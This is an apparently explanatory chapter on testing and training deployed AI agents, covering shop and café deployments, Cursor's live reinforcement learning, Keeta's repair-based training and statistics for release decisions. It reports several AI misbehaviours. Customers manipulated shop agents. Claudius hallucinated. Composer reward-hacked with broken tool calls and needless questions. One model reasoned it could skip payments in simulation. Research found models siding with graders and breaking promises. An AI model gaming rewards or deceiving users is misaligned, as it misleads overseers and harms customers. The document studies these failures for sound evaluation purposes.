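Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a similar agent in charge of a real shop for about a month. The shop, in the company's San Francisco office, consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that staff called Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler. The biggest change from the simulation was that customers could talk to Claudius on Slack.

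Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, as one might have expected from the simulation, and refused orders for harmful items. But it lost money, mostly because of what customers said to it. They talked it into providing discount codes, and then into applying the discounts to other orders. It also gave away items, including a tungsten cube. After one employee asked for a metal cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

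Claudius also didn't reliably learn from its mistakes. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

Vending-Bench could not have revealed the trouble with discounts, because its customers can't bargain. The simulation did give some warning of another failure. On March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. By the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, much as the simulated shopkeeper had tried to contact the FBI. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

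Its customers weren't typical, and many tried to make it misbehave. The shop might have lost less money in an ordinary office, but these weaknesses would also have taken longer to appear.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in several companies' offices, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in. During a "Happy Hour", an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to sell one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for help and cancelled the orders.

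### What changed in the second phase

In December, Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) described a much better business. Anthropic had moved the agent, Claudius, to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing prices, and a way to take payment before ordering. The inventory system now showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits.

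A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set targets. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A separate agent that designed custom clothing worked better, probably because it had a clearly different job.

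Weeks with a loss became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the forced checks among its most effective changes. That is plausible, because the agent had been quoting prices without looking anything up. But the evidence doesn't isolate their effect, because the models, tools and prompts all changed over the same months, and customers had grown tired of asking for discounts.

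Few people would have thought to simulate the remaining failures. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract to supply onions in January at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius tried to hire someone at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, to deter shoplifters. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, after another employee made an unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted.

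Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try to outwit the agents in the newspaper's newsroom. According to Futurism, a shopkeeping agent and a chief executive agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. A developer who had seen only the profits from Anthropic's offices would have overestimated how well the agents could resist a new group of determined customers.

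### From vending machines to stores and cafés

The December report is the latest on Anthropic's own shop, but Andon Labs has continued with larger businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the project grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. A store in San Francisco opened in April 2026, followed by a café in Stockholm. The agents in charge advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff.

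The café's early results were a poor guide to its later ones. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong trade two weeks after the café opened. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that the café went on to lose 6,000 (currency not given) over a few months. The agent, then running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had accepted one customer's request for a 99% discount. Andon Labs replaced the model with GPT-5.5, and results seemed to improve. But the agent had used Gemini during the unusual weeks of newspaper coverage after the opening, so the two models faced different conditions.

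GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate but made other mistakes. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours, it answered that they were ideal because the café had never made a sale outside them, although the café had never been open at any other time.

In August, the San Francisco store's agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. By September, a visitor had found the shop without customers and losing money fast, according to *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026). Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in the store except to advertise Andon Labs, in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. If so, the losses may be due as much to the idea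 for the store as to the agent, though the agent did choose what to sell.

Simulated shopkeepers did much better over the same period. The simulation had also changed in response to real deployments. According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 extended the test to a full year and added problems such as dishonest suppliers. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models also agreed on prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum it had proposed.

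The contrast with the empty store isn't surprising. The formula in the original benchmark gives every item a usual level of sales, so a sensibly stocked and priced machine will sell products, whereas a real store first has to attract customers.

More capable models may also notice that no real people are involved. A slide from the talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), shows Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A developer can't tell from this whether the agent would cheat a real customer, and a high simulated profit may include money gained by cheating simulated ones.

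### Many short conversations and one long deployment

Nubank's A/B test of Card Management covered 27,800 sessions and measured the change in self-service to within about 0.8 points. Andon Labs can't do anything similar with one café. Its months of sales figures aren't independent, because today's sales depend on last month's stock, prices and reputation, so the café's whole history is closer to a single observation.

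More shops would help, but the results would take months. Suppose a company assigned a new version at random to four of seven vending machines and left the old version on the other three. If each of the four machines with the new version earned more than any of the other three, the result would be fairly convincing, because chance alone would produce it only once in 35 times. A less clear-cut result would be weak evidence. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer shopkeeping benchmark, also notes that a final result by itself reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

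A long deployment can show an agent forgetting a policy it wrote months earlier or breaking a promise it made the week before. Short conversations can't show this, however many are run, if the agent starts each one afresh. Customers of a long-running agent also learn which requests work and tell their colleagues, as Anthropic's staff did with discounts. Nubank could observe some of this by following the same customers for several months, but its two measures cover only what happens during and just after each session.

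Nubank's approach therefore suits choosing between two versions of an agent whose job is already well understood. Running a single shop is a good way to find out what could go wrong before anyone knows what to measure. One incident is enough to justify a rule against selling below cost, although it can't show how often the agent would do so.

Andon Labs estimates how often an incident would recur by copying a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and simulating what happens next many times. The company did this after a listener asked its Gemini-run radio station for a song associated with Nazi marches and the station played it. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, but a model that plays it 10% of the time would still have about a 7%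 chance of never playing it in 25 trials.

Petersson reports that agents in these copies show much less sign of recognizing that they are in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The method is therefore well suited to testing a single decision, such as whether to grant a 99% discount. It is less suited to testing the months that follow, because simulated customers supply more and more of what the agent sees. All 25 trials also begin with the same history, so a company would need to copy several shops to learn how its agent behaves across shops in general.

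## Training an agent on its own live use

When complaints about Claude Code came in, people at Anthropic read them, tested the prompt line by line and decided what to delete. A company can also train the model on users' reactions, in which case software adjusts the weights without anyone having to decide what the agent should learn. A team can read, debate and delete a sentence in a prompt, but a training update makes small changes to billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them that the agent will, for example, ask more questions. If the update turns out badly, the company can restore the old weights, but it also loses whatever the update improved.

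Training on live use can draw on far more conversations than a team could read. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a company gives up performance indefinitely if it largely ignores the signal from these conversations and waits for people to decide when and how to update an agent. This is true only if the signal rewards the right behavior.

### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

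Cursor started with a simple case, the Tab model in its code editor, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trained it on which suggestions people accepted and rejected, using a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning.

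A policy is the model's set of probabilities for what to do in each situation. The training software lets the policy act partly at random and gives each action a number, the reward. It then makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. For a model with weights *θ*, the average reward *J* rises fastest in the direction

∇*J*(*θ*) = *E*[*R*(*s*, *a*) · ∇ log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a* | *s*)]

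Here *s* is the situation (such as the code and the cursor position), *a* is the action the model took, and *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability it gave that action. The term ∇ log *π* is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward *R* changes the weights to make the action more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one. *E* is the average over many requests.

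In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. The model therefore earns the most on average by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on factors such as the size of the suggestion.

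The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore seem to have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while dismissing fewer. The acceptance rate alone would not show this, because a model could raise it just by withholding suggestions in difficult cases.

The formula averages over actions chosen by the version in training, so records from an older version give the wrong average. Suppose the refund agent used to offer an exchange in 80% of conversations about ill-fitting shoes and now does so in 20%, refunding the rest directly. Offers are four times as common in the old records as they should be. A company can correct for this by weighting each record by its action's new probability divided by the old one, which is 0.25 for an offer and 4 for a direct refund. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning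 For Economics* (2026) notes that production systems log the probability of every action to allow this correction. But a few heavily weighted records can dominate the estimate, and weighting can't show how customers react to actions the old version never took. Cursor instead released each new Tab model and collected fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach on Composer, the model behind its coding agent. It had trained Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that training on live use removes the errors that come from simulating the user.

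Each cycle began with billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' work with the current version. Software in the editor recorded how users responded, and Cursor turned the responses into rewards, based partly on the model's edits. It then calculated how to change all the weights and ran the new version on its test suites, including its own CursorBench. If there were no significant regressions, it released the version. The cycle took about five hours, so all or nearly all of the data came from the version in training. Even then, the rewards were so noisy that each update needed a large batch.

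Cursor reported three results from A/B tests with Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor gave no margins of error or numbers of users. If 60% of edits normally survive and the first figure is a relative change, the rise is about 1.4 percentage points, and detecting it would take roughly 20,500 independent edits per version. Cursor has enough traffic for that, so chance is probably not the main problem. It is less clear what the results mean, because people also keep more edits when they check them less carefully, and a faster agent may annoy them less even if its code is no better.

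### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer also learned to score well without doing better work, which is called reward hacking. In the first case, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, meaning one that didn't follow the exact format required. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

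Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call is discarded and has no effect on training. Training therefore makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, broken calls become more likely, even though they are never rewarded directly. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they first noticed the problem.

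The second hack involved clarifying questions. A bad edit lowered Composer's reward, but a question couldn't, since the model hadn't written any code. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but it also learned to ask when an edit looked risky. Tab's reward favors making a suggestion once the chance of acceptance passes 25%, but a quirk in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize Composer's behavior.

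A shop could easily make the same mistake by training the refund agent only on ratings of completed refunds. The agent could then avoid every bad rating by continuing to ask about shoe sizes and never completing a refund.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including the way the company collects its data, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get work done are "less forgiving", so each hack in effect serves as a bug report.

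The two hacks give this argument only weak support. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but their reactions couldn't correct the model because Cursor had discarded those examples. Users' annoyance at needless questions didn't stop the fall in edits either, and Cursor had to change the reward. Developers can also catch cheating in simulation if, as in live use, they look at more than the score. During training on invented tasks, a later Cursor model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file and decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company found these workarounds with monitoring agents.

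Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. But users can reward the wrong thing, as when their ratings helped make GPT-4o flattering. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. The flattery increased people's trust in the models.

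Rewarding a pleasant manner can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to sound warmer gave wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often, and 11 points more often when the user had stated a belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's highest-reward replies. A developer can check for this before training by having people read a sample of the highest-reward replies.

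Cursor has some protection because users quickly get annoyed by code that doesn't run. But Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw can go unnoticed for months. The argument is therefore most convincing for faults that users notice before the company records their reaction. It is less convincing for a false refund confirmation, which a customer may give a thumbs-up before finding out that no refund was made.

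### Repairing the first wrong decision at Keeta

Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, trains its support agent on live conversations but does not use customer satisfaction as the reward. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain that most customers never rate a conversation, that ratings come only at the end, and that a customer may be unhappy about a late courier or the food rather than the agent.

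Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own, based on Google's open Gemma model. It first trained the model to imitate past conversations that had passed its checks. The share of simulated cases the model completed rose from 79.0% to 93.0%, but so did the share of test conversations with a confirmed fault (which Keeta calls "bad cases"), from 5.59% to 6.42%. The model had learned the procedures by imitation, but not how to avoid the mistakes it made when acting on its own. Keeta then ran the model on part of its live traffic and began a cycle of four steps.

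First, an outside model, not the one in training, inspects the live conversations around the clock. It can't see customers' ratings or which version of the agent replied, because either could bias its judgment. It sends the most suspicious cases for detailed analysis, along with some borderline ones and some that looked fine, so that new kinds of failure can be found. A separate reviewer then labels each case bad, expected or inconclusive. Only confirmed bad cases can lead to training.

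In one of them, a customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for desserts, but the order was never confirmed. The agent looked up an order from a different merchant, delivered three days earlier, and said that order had no refund request. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the mistake but then showed a card for the same old order. The customer confirmed the card, and the agent transferred the conversation to staff without ever checking the dessert order.

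In another conversation, a frustrated customer wanted a refund for a cancelled order, and the agent never said whether the refund was coming. A review eventually found that the agent was not at fault. The tool for identifying orders had returned nothing, and in that case Keeta's policy allowed the agent only to ask the customer to pick the order from a list. Using visible frustration as a training signal would have penalized the agent for following its instructions.

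The second step is to decide what caused the failure. It could be the model, the written policy, a tool, the inspection itself or a technical breakdown. Where possible, Keeta replays the conversation and changes one of these at a time. In the dessert case, the tool had also returned the wrong order, so the model may not have been the only cause. If the first error came from a tool, engineers repair the tool, even if the model made a mistake later. Otherwise the model might learn to work around a broken tool.

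If the model was at fault, the third step is to cut the conversation at the model's first wrong decision and write a replacement for only that decision. GPT-5.6 Sol proposes the smallest change that would correct it, and an independent check accepts or rejects the change. The repair can use only what the agent could have known at the time. Suppose a tool reported only that a courier hadn't picked up the food, but the agent said the restaurant was still preparing it. The repair may remove that claim but may not add the order's real status from a later message. It must also follow the policy in force on the day of the conversation.

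The last step is training. The model writes a new reply at the point where it went wrong. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, goes through that reply word by word, but its instructions also include the diagnosis and the repair. At each word, the training software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to possible next words. If *q*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for word *v* and *p*(*v*) is the student's, the loss is

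*ℓ* = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *q*(*v*) · ln(*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*))

The software sums the loss over the teacher's 32 most likely choices and treats a negative result as zero. Suppose the only possible continuations are asking which order the customer means and reporting on the old order. The teacher gives asking a probability of 90% and reporting 10%, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15, and training moves the student towards asking. Where the two copies agree, the loss is zero, so the rest of the model's behavior changes little.

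Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5. When the model had called a tool that didn't exist, the training software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that turn and trained the model to respond more as it would have with the reminder. Keeta uses no overall reward, but Cursor added this technique to ordinary reinforcement learning because one bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward.

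### What five rounds achieved

Keeta repeated the cycle five times between July and October 2026. The table shows the bad cases and completed cases for each version on the same simulated test of 559 cases. The last column compares each version's live satisfaction with that of GPT-5.4, which served other customers over the same days. Satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars.

| Version | Bad cases | Simulated cases completed | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
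|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 6.42% | 93.0% | −4.6 points |
| Round 1 | 4.35% | 93.1% | −8.0 points |
| Round 2 | 4.72% | 94.6% | −4.9 points |
| Round 3 | 4.47% | 95.3% | −3.1 points |
| Round 4 | 4.11% | 95.2% | +0.3 points |
| Round 5 | 1.97% | 94.1% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.60% | 96.8% | – |

The fall from 6.42% to 1.97%, from about 36 bad cases to 11, is too large to put down to chance. It wasn't steady, since the count stayed between about 23 and 26 from round 1 to round 4, and differences that small mean little. Keeta chose the round 5 version from four variants by their scores on this test, so 1.97% is probably a little too low. The failures used for training came from real customers, but the bad cases counted here came from simulated conversations that a model judged.

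The satisfaction results are less certain. Neither of the last two differences is statistically significant, and the p-value of 0.47 for round 5 implies a margin of error of nearly five points. The new model could be anywhere from three points worse than GPT-5.4 to six points better. After round 1, the satisfaction gap widened even though there were fewer bad cases, so neither measure can substitute for the other. If satisfaction is about equal, Keeta still has a practical reason to switch, because full replacement cuts the cost of serving each order by 70.5%, not counting research and extra staff.

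Jiang and colleagues also tried two more common training methods on the 280 repairs from the last round, starting from the round 4 model. The first was ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the text of each repair. The model broke down and produced one tool call after another, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a trial on a single case.

The second was preference training, in which the model learns to prefer the repair to its original mistake. The resulting agent handed customers to staff in its first reply. It completed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, but its bad-case rate was 1.88%, slightly lower than that of the version Keeta released. An agent that does very little has few chances to make a mistake, so a company that measured only bad cases would have picked this one.

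Jiang and colleagues think that a few hundred examples are too few for methods that imitate or compare fixed texts. Ordinary fine-tuning had worked well at the start, with about 50 times as much data. Their own method changes the model mainly where the diagnosis matters, which may explain its stability. But all three methods had the same training budget, which may not have suited the other two. Smaller updates, or ordinary conversations mixed in with the repairs, might have prevented the collapse. Jiang and colleagues also don't report how often Keeta correctly identifies the cause of a failure, and the model is trained on its wrong diagnoses too.

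### Training on feedback without meaning to

A developer who never calculates a reward may still be doing reinforcement learning. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (December 2025), Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues proved this for the common situation where users keep or share the outputs they like and a developer trains the model's next version on them.

The proof starts with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Suppose a model produces *N* outputs and people keep *N*<sub>+</sub> of them. Give each kept output a reward of 1 and each discarded one a reward of 0. The discarded outputs drop out of the policy gradient, which leaves

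(*N*<sub>+</sub> / *N*) × [average of ∇ log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*) over the kept outputs]

where *x* is the request and *y* the output. The part in brackets is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights when a model learns to imitate the kept outputs. The two methods therefore push the model the same way and differ only in the size of the step. Corrêa and colleagues extend the result to outputs kept from earlier versions, which count with weights like those in the shoe example.

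They also tried the process on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds. A program kept the correct solutions, and the model trained on them before trying the same puzzles again. After five rounds, it solved 154 block-stacking puzzles, up from 52. When it trained on all its attempts, right or wrong, it solved only 79, even though it had 4,017 examples instead of 356. Most of the improvement clearly came from selecting the correct solutions. But the program never misjudged a solution, whereas people may keep a wrong answer because it sounds right.

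Suppose a shop trains its refund agent on conversations in which the customer thanked it. When a payment fails, 20% of customers thank an agent that admits it and 90% thank one that claims the money is on its way. At first the agent makes the false claim in 10% of such cases. Among the conversations the shop keeps, the share is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 33%

If the next version imitates those conversations exactly, it will make the false claim 33% of the time. Two more rounds of this training raise the rate to 69% and then 91%. Nobody at the shop chose to reward lying, and each batch of training data would appear to come from satisfied customers.

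A developer who filters conversations for training should treat the filter as a reward and look for the easiest way to pass it. Keeping only conversations with a refund in the payments table would remove those where the agent falsely claimed to have issued one, but it would also remove those where the agent honestly reported that it had failed. A better filter would check that what the agent said matches the table.

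Developers have less control when they train on text from the web, because other people have already chosen which model outputs to post there. Corrêa and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's training data included text that people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share. They warn that this selection, which acts as an unstated reward, could work against a model's safety training, and that any bias in it could build up over several versions.

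### Models that learn what their grader wants

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its developer wants something else. While the grader rewards what the developer wants, it is hard to tell whether a model is following the grader or the developer. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the opposite.

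In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's belief about its grader therefore made a difference of 78 points, compared with 16 for the early version. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and even an invented EU law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

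These models had no safety training and worked mostly on coding tasks, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The graders also scored work in training, not the reactions of live users. But a company that trains on live use also has a grader, the software that turns users' behavior into rewards. When Cursor began to penalize broken tool calls, Composer may have learned that broken calls are bad, or only that they no longer earned rewards.

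Leaving such hacks uncorrected could be worse. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behavior by 33 points and the copy's by 86. With another model, Kimi K2.5, training to cheat increased the shift only from 2 points to 15. In both cases, the training also made the model follow the grader more on a style choice unrelated to cheating.

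## Deciding whether to release, continue, restrict or withdraw an agent

After a candidate has been through simulation, grading and a small live trial, the shop has to decide whether to release it, keep it running, restrict it to some tasks or customers, or withdraw it. Collecting more evidence doesn't always make the choice easier. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test self-driving systems, found that the most basic difficulty was judging whether the evidence was sufficient for a release. Participants reported no generally effective way to define "safe enough". Developers of self-driving cars have published unusually detailed accounts of how they make these decisions, though the cars aren't language-model agents.

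### What counts as good enough

The shop can compare a candidate agent with its current agent, its own staff, or a fixed limit on harm. Suppose the rates of wrong refunds are as follows.

| | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|
| Current agent | 1 in 500 |
| Candidate | 1 in 800 |
| Staff | 1 in 1,000 |
| The shop's limit | 1 in 2,000 |

The candidate makes fewer mistakes than the current agent but more than staff, and its error rate is over the limit. If the shop applies the limit only to new versions, it will keep an agent that makes 60% more mistakes than the candidate it rejected. If it applies the limit to everyone, it will have to stop its own staff from paying refunds, because they exceed the limit too. It could instead apply the limit to the service as a whole. If an employee has to approve every refund and catches 80% of the candidate's mistakes, only one refund in 4,000 is wrong.

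There is a good case for making the limit stricter for an agent than for staff. An employee who misreads the refund policy affects only the customers they serve, while an agent can make the same mistake with every customer. But a limit that is too strict also does harm if it keeps a worse service in place.

Rules for self-driving cars mostly judge safety against human driving, which *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found to be the baseline in both the United Nations and European Union regulations it examined. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common version of this standard called positive risk balance, which requires that switching the system on reduces risk on average. A system could meet that standard and still be dangerous in one setting, so *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes separate criteria for overall risk and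 for risk in particular scenarios.

Keeta, the food-delivery service that wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own model, compares the two on quality *Q*, the rate of serious rule violations *H* and cost *K*. Jiang and colleagues define a successful replacement by three conditions:

*Q*<sub>new</sub> ≥ *Q*<sub>old</sub> − *δ*, *H*<sub>new</sub> ≤ *H*<sub>old</sub>, *K*<sub>new</sub> < *K*<sub>old</sub>

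The new model can therefore be slightly worse in quality, by up to *δ*, but it must not break serious rules more often, because more pleasant replies don't make up for forbidden refunds. Both conditions must hold under every set of policies and tools, not just on average.

Checking each kind of request separately takes far more data. In the last live comparison, Keeta's model was 5.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in satisfaction on food quality and 3.3 points behind on refunds and compensation. There were few ratings for each kind of request, so either difference could be due to chance.

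### Showing that a candidate is no worse

An A/B test can find no significant difference even when the candidate is worse. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. The shop first chooses the largest loss it would accept, called the margin, and the candidate has to show that its loss is smaller. If *p* is the success rate and SE the standard error of the difference, the candidate passes when

(*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub>) − 1.96 × SE > −margin

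With a success rate of 80% and a margin of two points, the test needs about 6,400 conversations per version, as many as an ordinary test needs to detect a two-point change. An equally good candidate then passes about 80% of the time. The standard error of the difference is 0.7 points, so to pass, the candidate's measured rate can be at most 0.6 points lower.

Jiang and colleagues describe Keeta's final model as level with GPT-5.4 in live satisfaction, although it could be about three points worse. That result would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of four points but fail one with a margin of two. They don't give a value for the margin, *δ*. A team should choose the margin before it sees the result, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one that the candidate meets.

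Small losses can also add up. Suppose each new version is half a point worse than the one before. With the two-point margin, each has about a 56% chance of passing. After ten such releases, the success rate has fallen from 80% to 75%, even though every version passed a sound test against its predecessor. In drug trials, statisticians call this problem biocreep.

The shop can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version. It might reject any release that scores more than two points below January's agent, however many releases come in between. That requires keeping January's agent in use for a small random group of customers, or at least rerunning it in simulation.

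Keeta has used GPT-5.4 as a fixed comparison of this kind. If GPT-5.4 stops serving customers altogether, Keeta will lose that comparison just when it depends entirely on its own model.

### Harms too rare to count

A margin of two points is useless for wrong refunds if the shop allows only one in 2,000. The developer needs to know how high the true rate could be when tests have found no wrong refunds at all. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

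(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a limit of one in 2,000, the shop needs 6,000 trials without a wrong refund. After 500 live conversations without one, it knows only that the rate is probably below 0.6%, which is 12 times the limit.

If one refund is wrong, the bound rises to about 4.7 / *n*, and the shop needs roughly 9,500 trials. An agent's error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent that sends a wrong refund once in 4,000 requests, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 6,000 trials without an error. At one in 20,000, the chance is 74%.

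The shop can easily run 6,000 simulated refunds, but the resulting bound holds only for situations like those it simulated. Suppose the simulation covers 98% of real customers' requests and the agent handles all of those correctly. If it fails on 5% of the remaining 2%, its overall failure rate is one in 1,000, twice the limit. If the shop runs 60 scenarios 100 times each, it learns a lot about those 60, but for other requests its evidence is closer to 60 trials than to 6,000. The grader also has to catch every wrong refund, or a result with no failures may only mean that the grader missed some.

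No developer can collect enough direct evidence about the worst harms before release. The safety integrity framework gives the example of ten deaths in a billion hours of manual driving. By the rule of three, a self-driving system would have to drive 300 million hours without a death to show that it was no worse. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, therefore uses near misses too. The company predicts collision rates from real collisions, near collisions and simulations of how events could have turned out. The shop can similarly count wrong refunds that the agent proposed but an employee or a software limit stopped.

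The shop can also make each mistake less costly by capping refunds. With a cap of $50 per refund, a wrong-refund rate of 0.6% costs at most 30 cents per request on average. One wrong $600 refund in 2,000 requests would cost the same average amount, so 500 clean conversations may be enough evidence for small refunds. The shop should also cap the total per customer and per day, because someone who discovers a trick can use it again. A cap doesn't help customers whose valid refunds the agent refuses, so the shop has to count those refusals separately.

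An employee's approval reduces both the number of mistakes and their cost, as long as the employee reads the proposals. If reviewers catch nine out of ten wrong refunds, an agent that proposes one wrong refund in every 200 requests meets the limit of one in 2,000.

### Two published release rules

Keeta puts each candidate through three steps. The candidate first has to score at least as well offline as the version in use. It then serves some live customers while GPT-5.4 serves the rest, and finally a person has to approve it. The offline score is

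*S* = ½ × [*A* + (100 − *B*)]

where *A* is the percentage of simulated cases completed and *B* the percentage of bad cases. The round 5 version scored 96.07 and the round 4 version 95.53. The agent that avoided mistakes by handing customers straight to staff scored only 56.61, so the rule easily rejected it.

But the rule lets a gain in one measure offset a loss in the other. A candidate with 99% of cases completed and 6.8% bad would score 96.1 and pass against the round 5 version, even though its rate of bad cases would be more than three times as high. The round 2 version passed despite a slightly higher rate of bad cases than its predecessor, because it completed more cases. The rule also doesn't account for chance. Round 4 beat round 3 by 0.11, or about one conversation out of 559.

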